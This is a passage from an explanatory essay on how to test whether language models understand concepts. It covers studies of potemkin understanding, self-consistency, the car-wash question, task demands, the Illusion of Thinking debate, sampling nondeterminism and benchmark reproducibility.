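$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

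So a person who is right about every case in $S$ is right about all other cases too. This is guaranteed only for interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. A program that counted syllables correctly in common words but wrongly in rare ones would reject the 5-8-5 poem and pass the test, then misjudge other poems. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding if it passes a keystone set without having the correct interpretation. The name comes from the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

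They took a correct definition as the keystone and chose 32 concepts, 12 from literature (such as the slant rhyme), 9 from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models defined each concept and then had to use it in three ways:

- to classify an example, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme;
- to generate an example that met extra conditions, such as including the word "gravity";
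- to edit an example, such as filling the gap in a haiku.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then made mistakes with a concept they had defined correctly.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
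| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The classifying column gives half the published figures. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classifying error rate so that 1 would mean no better than guessing, since a model that guesses between yes and no is wrong half the time. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. The post halves all three columns, although only the classifying figures had been doubled.

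#### Does the argument work?

The LessWrong post's stronger objection is that students often memorise definitions and problem types, pass the exam and still cannot apply what they have learned. If many people can define weak dominance but cannot produce an example of it, then a definition was never a keystone for people, and a model that does the same is failing in a way that people do. The experiment had no human comparison group that could settle this. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but examples picked for their strangeness do not show how people would have done on the whole test.

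They partly anticipated the objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, to pass. Later performance was only modestly better. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered all ten further questions correctly, which is a harsh standard. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it in only about 60% of cases, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

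Some of the errors may also have little to do with the concepts. For several game theory concepts, every number in the payoff table had to be different, so a model could construct a valid zero-sum game and still fail for repeating a 3. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9% of examples in game theory but 41% in psychology, where the examples were Reddit posts and the right answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists. Whether a post shows "naive cynicism" is more debatable than whether an outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

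The error rates directly support the conclusion that a model's correct definition of a concept is weak evidence that it can use the concept, and no human comparison is needed. A separate conclusion is that exams designed for people are invalid for models, because models misunderstand in ways that people never do. This depends on how regular human misunderstandings are, which Mancoridis and colleagues assume and do not measure.

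Queloz and Beckmann accept that a model can explain a concept correctly and still fail to use it, but they reject the word "illusion". They argue that something lies behind the appearance of understanding, since GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and spot its own bad rhyme. Nobody can tell from the answers alone whether the mechanism for producing rhymes was missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden by another.

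Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on newer models. All seven models in the table are at least a year and a half old, so their results are weak evidence of how often current models fail in this way.

### Models that mark their own answers

Having people mark thousands of answers is slow, so Mancoridis and colleagues also designed an automatic test:

1. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions.
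2. If it is right, it writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them.
3. It also rewrites each answer so that it contains a subtle error.
4. In a separate prompt, the model marks the answers. It should accept the originals and reject the altered ones.

In one case the model wrote, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It asked how the two speakers were related, answered that they were third cousins, and then marked this correct answer as incorrect. The children of two brothers are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren are third cousins, so the speakers are third cousins.

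Across nine models, the mark a model gave its own answer differed from the expected mark about 31% of the time (0.62 on the doubled scale), ranging from 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that if a model rejects its own answer, the answer or the marking was wrong, and either way the model has misunderstood something. The test misses the mistake when a model accepts a bad answer, so the true rate must be higher.

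The 31% isn't strictly a lower bound, because it includes some failures that are not failures to understand the concept. The model may write a bad question that has no clear answer, and a disagreement then shows poor question-writing. The marking instructions required the model to accept only answers that were completely correct, including their reasoning, so it could reject a right answer over a trivial flaw. Careful people also overlook errors that someone has deliberately made subtle.

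A simpler test gave different results. The researchers had models produce examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts, then asked them in a separate prompt whether each was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases. The reasoning model o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before it answers, did so in under 2%, although it scored lower than GPT-4o on MMLU. The LessWrong post reports the same pattern in DeepSeek's models but offers no explanation. At the least, the two tests cannot both be good measures of a single ability.

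#### The 2026 study

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) extended the method to ten models, most of them more recent, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They drew questions from five benchmarks and had the models name the concept behind each one, ending up with 491 concepts and 3,951 tests. In each test, a model is asked to produce something with a certain property and then to judge whether its output has that property.

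The twelve kinds of test fall into three groups. In some, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and must then solve it. In others, it writes a sound, faulty or incomplete justification for an answer, then assesses it. In the rest, it lists examples or attributes of a concept and checks its own list. Gemini 2.5, for example, described the six-yard line in a football stadium as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that the line had all of these attributes.

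Chance agreement differs between the tests, so Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted for it. If $C$ is the share of cases in which a model agrees with itself and $p$ is the share expected by chance, the adjusted score is

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p}$$

A model that picks the right one of five options 60% of the time, where chance would give 20%, scores $(0.6 - 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5$. On average, models scored 0.89 when they judged a single example they had written, 0.60 when they judged a list of examples, and about zero when they judged a justification they had deliberately left incomplete.

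GPT-4o, the oldest of the ten models, was close to perfect on several of the tests with examples and attributes. A year earlier, it had contradicted itself in about a third of cases on a very similar test. The two studies used different concepts and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o, but anyone who had seen only one of them would have a firm and probably mistaken view of how consistent the model is.

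Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether consistency is a useful sign that a model makes fewer mistakes. They used a collection of medical errors that models had made and doctors had confirmed, and counted how often each of the ten models repeated them. The more consistent models repeated more of the errors, even after the researchers adjusted for medical exam scores. They estimated that a 0.2 increase in consistency was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating an error.

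The finding is based on differences among only ten models. Within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict errors on that concept. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out the test with incomplete justifications. Many of the medical errors were omissions, such as not saying when to go to hospital, so a model that endorses incomplete reasoning might make the same omissions. A tendency to say yes can also look like consistency, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they did not fully separate the two.

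Even so, a consistent model could be dangerous. If it contains an error about chest pain, it will write bad advice and then rate it as correct. Self-agreement is a form of reliability, but a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case needs validity as well. If the model disagrees with its own diagnosis, she at least has a reason to doubt it.

### Choosing tests that work together

Since each kind of test has its own weakness, several can be much more informative than one, provided that their weaknesses differ. The odds formula shows by how much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model which understands a concept passes each of three tests 80% of the time, and one which doesn't passes 30% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that it understands by $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.7$. If the tests go wrong independently, three passes multiply the odds by

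$$2.7^3 \approx 19$$

and raise a starting probability of 20% to about 83%. But suppose that the same memorised material gets a model through all three. The second and third passes then add nothing, the odds rise only by a factor of 2.7, and the probability ends up at 40%. Three collections of false-belief stories in the same style are closer to the second case. A false-belief story, a question about what Mary will do next and a game against a partner whose habits the model has to work out are closer to the first.

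New test items help keep out memorised material. Mancoridis and colleagues wrote some of their literary examples themselves and took others from poetry competitions held after each model's training data ended. This is a good precaution, but it stops working once the examples are online and later models train on them.

Control items show whether a right answer came from the ability being tested or from a habit. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives results for 20 flawed and 20 valid items of one type. With the same prompt, GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of the flawed items but also 15 of the valid ones, while Gemini 4 Argon rejected only 3 of the flawed items and none of the valid ones. The two were about equally accurate, with 24 and 23 right answers out of 40, but a test with only flawed items would have made GPT-6-Luna look far better.

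A control can also be a condition in which the model gets no new information. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) describes an experiment on whether models abandon a correct answer after seeing other models' answers. The researchers also asked all ten models for a final answer without showing them anything new. GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned a correct answer in 12.79% of those cases, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 hardly ever changed their answers. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed changes that happen anyway to the other models' influence.

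A human comparison group should answer the same items under the same instructions as the model. Their answers show whether only models make a given mistake. They can also expose bad questions, such as an MMLU item reproduced in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) that lists "irrelevant conclusion" and its Latin name as separate answers.

Someone who wanted to know whether a chatbot understands puns could combine these methods in a small test. She would write twenty new puns and make a spoiled copy of each, as "wyvern" spoils the dragon pun. The chatbot would sort the forty sentences in separate sessions, so that it never saw a pun with its spoiled copy, and a few friends would sort them too. She would then tell the chatbot that the spoiled sentences had lost their jokes and ask it to repair them. A chatbot that called everything a pun would fail on the spoiled copies. One that had only learned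 to spot odd-sounding phrases might sort the sentences well, but it would struggle to find the word that restores each joke.

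## Does one wrong answer show that a model does not understand?

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. Should he walk or drive? All four said walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The question spread across social media, and the error looks damning, because anyone who understands what a car wash does knows that the car has to be there. But a wrong answer like this has at least four possible explanations:

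- The model slipped by chance and would usually get the question right.
- The task made some demand unrelated to the understanding in question, and the model failed at that.
- The question is faulty, so people who understand the situation get it wrong too.
- The model has a real gap in its understanding.

### Why did the chatbots say walk?

Chance explains some of the errors. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked 53 models the question once each, and 42 gave the wrong answer, walk. He then asked each model ten more times. GLM-4.7, which had been wrong at first, was right in six of the ten runs. Sonar had first answered drive, reasoning that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes, but it answered walk in all ten later runs. However, 33 models were wrong in all ten runs, which is hard to explain by chance.

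A survey company put the same question to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, and 28.5% of them said walk. Presumably nearly all of them know how a car wash works, but they only had to choose between two buttons and had little reason to think for long. Suppose that a model that understands the situation answers wrongly as often as they did, and that one that doesn't is wrong 90% of the time (an invented figure). One wrong answer is then evidence against understanding, but far from proof. It multiplies the odds that the model understands by $0.285/0.9 \approx 0.32$, which lowers a probability of 50% to 24%.

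The rest of the prompt can also change the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only a short set of instructions on how to reason, answered "drive" in all 100 runs and mentioned each time that the car had to be there. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts of the kind a commercial product uses, it answered "drive" in 0 of 20 runs with one prompt and 6 of 20 with the other.

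To look for a real gap, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, turned questions of this type into minimal pairs, with a second version in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk. Li and colleagues scored each model's selectivity:

$$S = p_{\text{present}} - p_{\text{absent}}$$

Here $p_{\text{present}}$ is how often the model chooses the action the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and $p_{\text{absent}}$ is how often it chooses that action when the requirement doesn't apply. A model that always answers "drive" in either case scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

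People scored 0.87 on 100 such pairs, a slightly inflated figure because the same people's ratings decided which pairs to keep. Ten models scored between 0.41 (Llama 4 Scout) and 0.88 (DeepSeek V4 Pro). Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a requirement, but in 18% of trials it acted on one that wasn't there. The models were worst at questions like the original, in which an object must be at the destination. They got 73% of those right when the requirement applied, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement.

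Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the probabilities that seven freely available models gave to "walk" and "drive". A model that had grasped that the car must be at the car wash would favour driving at every distance. Six of the seven favoured walking at short range and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, so the need for the car had only made driving more likely. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this influence of the stated distance "salience bias".

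So the gap is real, but much narrower than a failure to understand anything. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance when Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of two words. Yet when Wunderlich had it write out an answer with reasons, it said "drive" in only one of ten runs. Whether this model appears to know that the car must be there depends on how it is tested.

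### Demands unrelated to the ability

Developmental psychologists have long faced this problem when testing children. A child may have the ability being tested and still fail because she misunderstood the question or had to remember too many things at once. Psychologists call such obstacles task demands. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories adds a task demand, because the child now has to read as well. Using larger numbers does not, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder.

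*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested 13 models that are old and small by current standards. It measured each ability in two ways, one more demanding than the other. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the more demanding test, the model had to write the price of the coat. The less demanding test compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct answer, $1.50, and to a tempting wrong answer.

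Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the difference was larger for smaller models. That pattern was statistically clear for three of the four abilities, but not for problems like the one about the coat. An ability that seems to appear only in large models may therefore also be present in smaller ones that fail because the test is too demanding.

But a less demanding test can also give false credit. On problems like the one about the coat, the smallest models ranked the correct answer slightly above the tempting one, but ranked some unusual third answer above both. A test that compares only the first two answers counts this as a success, even though such a model would have given a nonsensical price if asked for one.

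#### Asking about grammar or measuring probabilities

Linguists disagree about how to test a model's grammar. Dentella and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and reported low accuracy and a tendency to say yes. Hu and Frank think such questions place an extra demand on the model, because using grammar correctly is different from judging it. They prefer to check whether a model gives "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

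Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object that a sentence can be improbable for many reasons. They measured surprisal, which is higher the less probable a text is:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{text})$$

The study took sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd) or "cold laptops" (nonsensical). In all eight models, all three changes produced higher surprisal, a measure of how improbable a model rates the text, than a normal sentence did. But nonsense like "cold laptops" produced higher surprisal than bad grammar in every model, and oddities like "cold tears" produced about as much as bad grammar in seven of the eight. The ungrammatical sentences therefore could not be identified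 from surprisal alone.

This is a good argument against treating low probability as a sign of bad grammar. It is weaker against comparing two sentences that say the same thing, since changing "cold water" to "cold laptops" changes the message, but changing it to "water cold" does not. Hu and her colleagues accept that an unlikely message can affect probability more than grammar does, so they keep the message as constant as they can. The models in the new study did prefer "cold water" to "water cold".

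Leivada and colleagues' second objection is harder to answer. A model may prefer "cold water" only because those words appeared in that order many times in its training data. A researcher could check this with adjectives and nouns that almost never occur together, so that familiarity with the phrase could not help. Researchers who measure probabilities don't need the model to answer a question, but they still have to show that the probabilities reflect knowledge of grammar.

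### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, a group at Apple published a study whose title suggested that reasoning models only seem to think. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
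- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Each model had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to about zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. Near the point of collapse, models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

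Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus, blamed the tests. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. For $N$ pairs and a boat that holds $k$ people, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition for a solution as

$$k \geq 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \leq 2k - 1$$

With a boat that holds three, the puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs, yet models had been marked wrong for failing with six or more. Shojaee and colleagues removed those impossible puzzles in a revised version. Accuracy still collapsed, because models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

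Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi required too much writing. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, at about 10 tokens each. But eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models stopped early by choice, since some had written that they would not list every move. This doesn't fit most of the failures very well, because with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, before the models could have run out of space.

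Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. This shows that they could state the method, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

A better explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is

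$$0.99^{31} \approx 0.73, \qquad 0.99^{255} \approx 0.08, \qquad 0.99^{1023} \approx 0.00003$$

for five, eight and ten disks. Accuracy collapses even though the model is equally good at every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a later test with ten disks, labelled in a scrambled order so that memorised solutions would not work. Accuracy collapsed again as the required number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model of small accumulating errors. Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out something similar by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and it still collapsed. But that only removes the randomness of sampling, and the most probable token can also be wrong.

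Accumulating errors do not explain all of the failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It also failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare online. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the original finding, that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures without tools and failed some short planning puzzles. Their collapse on the Tower of Hanoi does not show that they failed to understand it.

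### Matching the conditions for people and machines

Researchers who compare species know how easily a test can be unfair. In the mirror test, they mark an animal's body and see whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that recognises itself might still fail because it doesn't care about the mark. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts the psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 argument that comparisons between people and machines should likewise separate competence from performance.

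Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers usually apply the distinction in only one direction, doubting a model's successes but taking its failures at face value. They call taking failures at face value "auxiliary oversight". They also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing an ability because the model's method differs from a person's, such as wrongly denying that a model can add because it uses an unfamiliar but general method.

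Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at handling sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When he gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Giving both sides the same procedure can be unfair too. Goldberg and colleagues repeated one of Dentella's grammar tests but stopped people from rereading the sentences. People's accuracy fell, which closed the gap with the models. Leivada and colleagues point out that the restriction handicaps only people, because a model doesn't forget the start of a sentence the way a person does. To find out who knows the grammar, it makes more sense to let people reread and give models examples than to test both under identical conditions.

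It is also easy to overestimate how well people do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Wunderlich first claims that any human instinctively knows to drive to the car wash, but later in the same article reports that more than a quarter of people said to walk.

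### When an excuse is legitimate

If we take every success as proof that a model has an ability and attribute every failure to a flaw in the test, no result can count against the claim that the model has the ability, and testing it is pointless.

Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for blaming a model's failure on a task demand. The demand must lower performance, and it must be independent of the ability being tested. The second condition is often hard to judge. Models can solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but they do worse if the alphabet is shuffled. Webb and colleagues blamed this drop on the counting that a shuffled alphabet requires, because models count badly unless they can run a program. Yet someone could reasonably say that keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar order is part of solving the puzzle.

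If the excuse is right, models should recover when they get help with counting. Any legitimate excuse should lead us to expect an improvement once the obstacle is gone, and preferably we should state that expectation before anyone runs the test. The help must not supply the answer, and the improvement must come from the ability in question. Li and colleagues tried several prompts that might have helped models notice hidden requirements. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made almost no difference when a requirement applied, and made it about 5 points more likely to act on one that didn't. Only one of the 12 planned comparisons showed a reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.04. Sonnet 4.6's perfect score on the car wash question also needs a check for whether the model acts on the requirement when it doesn't apply, using a question about buying a gift card.

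We can judge the explanations for the puzzle failures in this way. Giving the models the method did not help, as it should have if their only problem was finding it. The models also failed the 11-move River Crossing, which they should have solved if the only problem was the length of the answers. The theory of accumulating errors predicted how accuracy would fall as the number of moves grew, and the later test supported that prediction.

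Some failures are hard to blame on the demands of the task. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) found that reasoning models' scores still fluctuated strongly between versions of simple problems that had the same structure and difficulty. A task demand could explain this only if it were present in some versions and absent from others.

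Even a legitimate excuse for a wrong answer does little to help someone who has to rely on the model while the obstacle is still there. A customer whose chatbot runs on Sonnet 4.6 with the longer of those commercial prompts will get bad advice about the car wash, even if the model answers well without those prompts.

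## Does a model answer the same way when asked again or in other words?

When Wunderlich asked GLM-4.7 whether to walk or drive to the car wash, its first answer was to walk, but in six of ten further runs the answer was to drive. Anyone who judged its understanding from a single session would have been right or wrong largely by luck.

People who doubt an answer often rephrase the question, but the reworded question is also a new run. If the answer changes, they will probably think the new wording caused it, although repeating the original question might also have produced a different answer.

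### Why the same prompt gets different replies

Most of the variation comes from sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software picks that token with probability

$$P_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens. Suppose a model has to answer in one word and gives "walk" a probability of 0.6 and "drive" 0.4. It will output "walk" 60% of the time at temperature 1, about 69% at 0.5 and about 98% at 0.1. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

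A low temperature makes answers more repeatable but no more likely to be right. The model in this example gives the correct answer in 40% of runs at temperature 1 and in none at temperature 0, though its underlying probabilities are the same. Testing at temperature 0 shows which answer is most probable but not how probable it is.

In practice, replies can differ even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this to the way servers handle many users at once:

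1. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. With three digits of precision, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1238 rounds to 1240.
2. A server processes requests from several users together. The number of requests affects how the software splits up its sums, and so the order in which it adds.
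3. The model's probabilities therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, a different one may come out on top.
4. That token joins the context, and the rest of the reply follows from it.

So a reply can depend on how many strangers are using the service, although none of their text reaches the model.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless. Rounding may matter more for models that reason at length before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a small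 difference early on can change the reasoning that follows and affect whether the final answer is right.

When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix increased the running time in a speed test from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that is about 34% slower on average. That version also lets users fix the random numbers used in sampling, so they can reproduce a reply exactly at higher temperatures. This helps people check an experiment, but reproducing the same reply adds no evidence about the model.

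Companies also change the model behind a product's name, sometimes without saying so at the time. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) cite research by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, about the same as guessing. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also suspect that GPT-5.6 Sol got worse within days during their July 2026 trial. OpenAI reported changes to the model on 29 July, the day after the trial ended. A user who gets a different answer in a new session can't tell from the answer whether sampling, the server or an update caused the change.

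### What a string of right answers shows

Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers a question correctly in one run. In $k$ independent runs,

$$P(\text{right every time}) = p^k, \qquad P(\text{right at least once}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, it will solve it in all of five independent sessions with probability $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$, and in at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$. Two researchers could therefore describe the same behaviour differently, one reporting that the model nearly always solves the problem and the other that it hardly ever does.

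The right measure depends on how easily the user can check the answers. A programmer who can test each program a model writes may need only one success in five attempts. The doctor with the puzzling case can't check five diagnoses so easily, so she needs the model to be right every time she asks. Counting a single success is also a poor test of understanding when the answer is easy to guess. On a question with two possible answers, such as whether to walk or drive, tossing a coin gets at least one of five attempts right 97% of the time.

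An average over many questions can hide very different kinds of inconsistency. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mehta in which the success rate of an agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions) fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight only $0.6^8 \approx 2\%$ of the time. It did much better than that, so it must have nearly always completed some tasks and usually failed others. But its results still varied between runs, because if it had always completed the same 60% of tasks and never the others, its score would have stayed at 60%.

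Even a perfect record leaves room for failures. Suppose a model succeeds in ten runs out of ten, and let $f$ be its true failure rate. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-f)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

So a model that succeeds ten times out of ten could still fail about a quarter of the time. The models that answered "walk" in all ten of Wunderlich's runs might still answer "drive" up to 26% of the time. GLM-4.7 was right in six runs out of ten, which fits a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

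Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given short reasoning instructions, which puts its failure rate below about 3%. This limit applies only to that prompt, since the same model did far worse inside longer commercial prompts.

### How much replies vary in practice

How much a model's answers vary depends heavily on how much freedom the question leaves. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for things to do with a plastic bottle. They gave each model ten versions of the request, 100 times each, using each company's default settings. Software scored the ideas for originality and counted how many each reply contained.

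Differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt made up 10.6% of the variance in originality and 33.7% in the number of ideas. In standard deviations, the spread between runs was about a third of the overall spread for originality and nearly three-fifths for the number of ideas. One reply is therefore a rough guide to how original a model's ideas are, and a worse guide to how many it will give. A different list of uses for a bottle can be just as good, so neither figure is a failure rate.

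At the other extreme, Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, asked models to judge other models' replies by giving one of two verdicts, such as "harmful" or "not harmful". They repeated each of 534 items five times at temperature 0, using 12 models and three prompts. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every combination of model and prompt.

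This stability is impressive, but the conditions favoured it. The temperature was as low as possible, and a verdict can stay the same while the explanation changes completely. If the Feynman experiment had recorded only whether each reply placed his birth in New York, all 1,000 replies would have agreed. Biskupski and Kleber measured agreement separately from correctness, so a judge that called everything harmful would have scored 100% on agreement. The best models also did well on correctness. Biskupski and Kleber did not test whether verdicts stayed the same when an item was reworded, which they suggest as future work.

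#### When a stable list is wrong

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, chose a task between these extremes. Eight freely available models had to list the rules and conditions contained in a prompt, and most of these were explicitly marked for copying. For two runs that produce lists $A$ and $B$, Sarkar measured the overlap as

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between two lists is the number of items in both divided by the number in at least one. If one run lists five rules and another lists the same five plus a sixth, the overlap is $5/6 \approx 0.83$. The models' average overlaps ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. In 72% of model-prompt combinations, the runs did not all return the same list. The average overlap was only 0.22 in a second experiment, which used real prompts without markings and mostly different models.

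Sarkar then checked how far the ranking of the models could be trusted. He redrew the set of prompts at random thousands of times and ranked the models again each time. GPT-OSS-120B came last in 99% of these rankings, but the top two models each kept their places in only 68%, and the first-place model had been measured on just three prompts. Two equally sensible ways of combining repeated measurements also gave different results for four of the eight models.

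The more consistent model was not always the more accurate one. Mistral Large 3 gave slightly more consistent answers than the much smaller Ministral 3 (0.80 against 0.77), but it found only 84% of the marked items, compared with 94% for Ministral 3. Someone who chose between them by repeating questions would have picked the less accurate one.

Sarkar also admits that he couldn't verify which version of a model had answered him. If the company had replaced a model during the study without announcing it, the change would have looked like random variation. Nobody can now repeat the whole experiment, because the company stopped offering four of the eight models about a month after he finished measuring.

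#### From one day to the next

GardenBench tracks changes over time by sending the same prompts to models at the same hour each day. Its about 100 short tests include decoding a word, naming a bird from a photograph and reading a transit map. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report results for 16 models from 17 to 31 August 2026, though they ran some of the expensive models less often because of budget limits. Scores moved up and down, with no steady trend for any model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lower on the 23rd and 26th.

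Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and get worse after release. Their August results don't show this, because they ran the tests only once on each day and chance could have produced similar movements. Suppose a model has a 73% chance of passing each of 100 tests, which was GPT-5.6 Sol's average score. From chance alone, its daily score would have a standard deviation of

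$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{100}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points. The figure would be lower if the model always passed some tests and always failed others. But GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, only one point less, so the two could easily swap places without either having changed.

The largest swings came from DeepSeek's two models. They can't process images, so they took only the 35 or so text tests, and scores vary more on a shorter test. Several runs on each day would show whether scores differ more between days than within a single day.

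### The same request in a different form

In 2023 and 2024, two large studies found that small changes in wording or layout greatly affected the answers of the models of the time, even when the meaning stayed the same.

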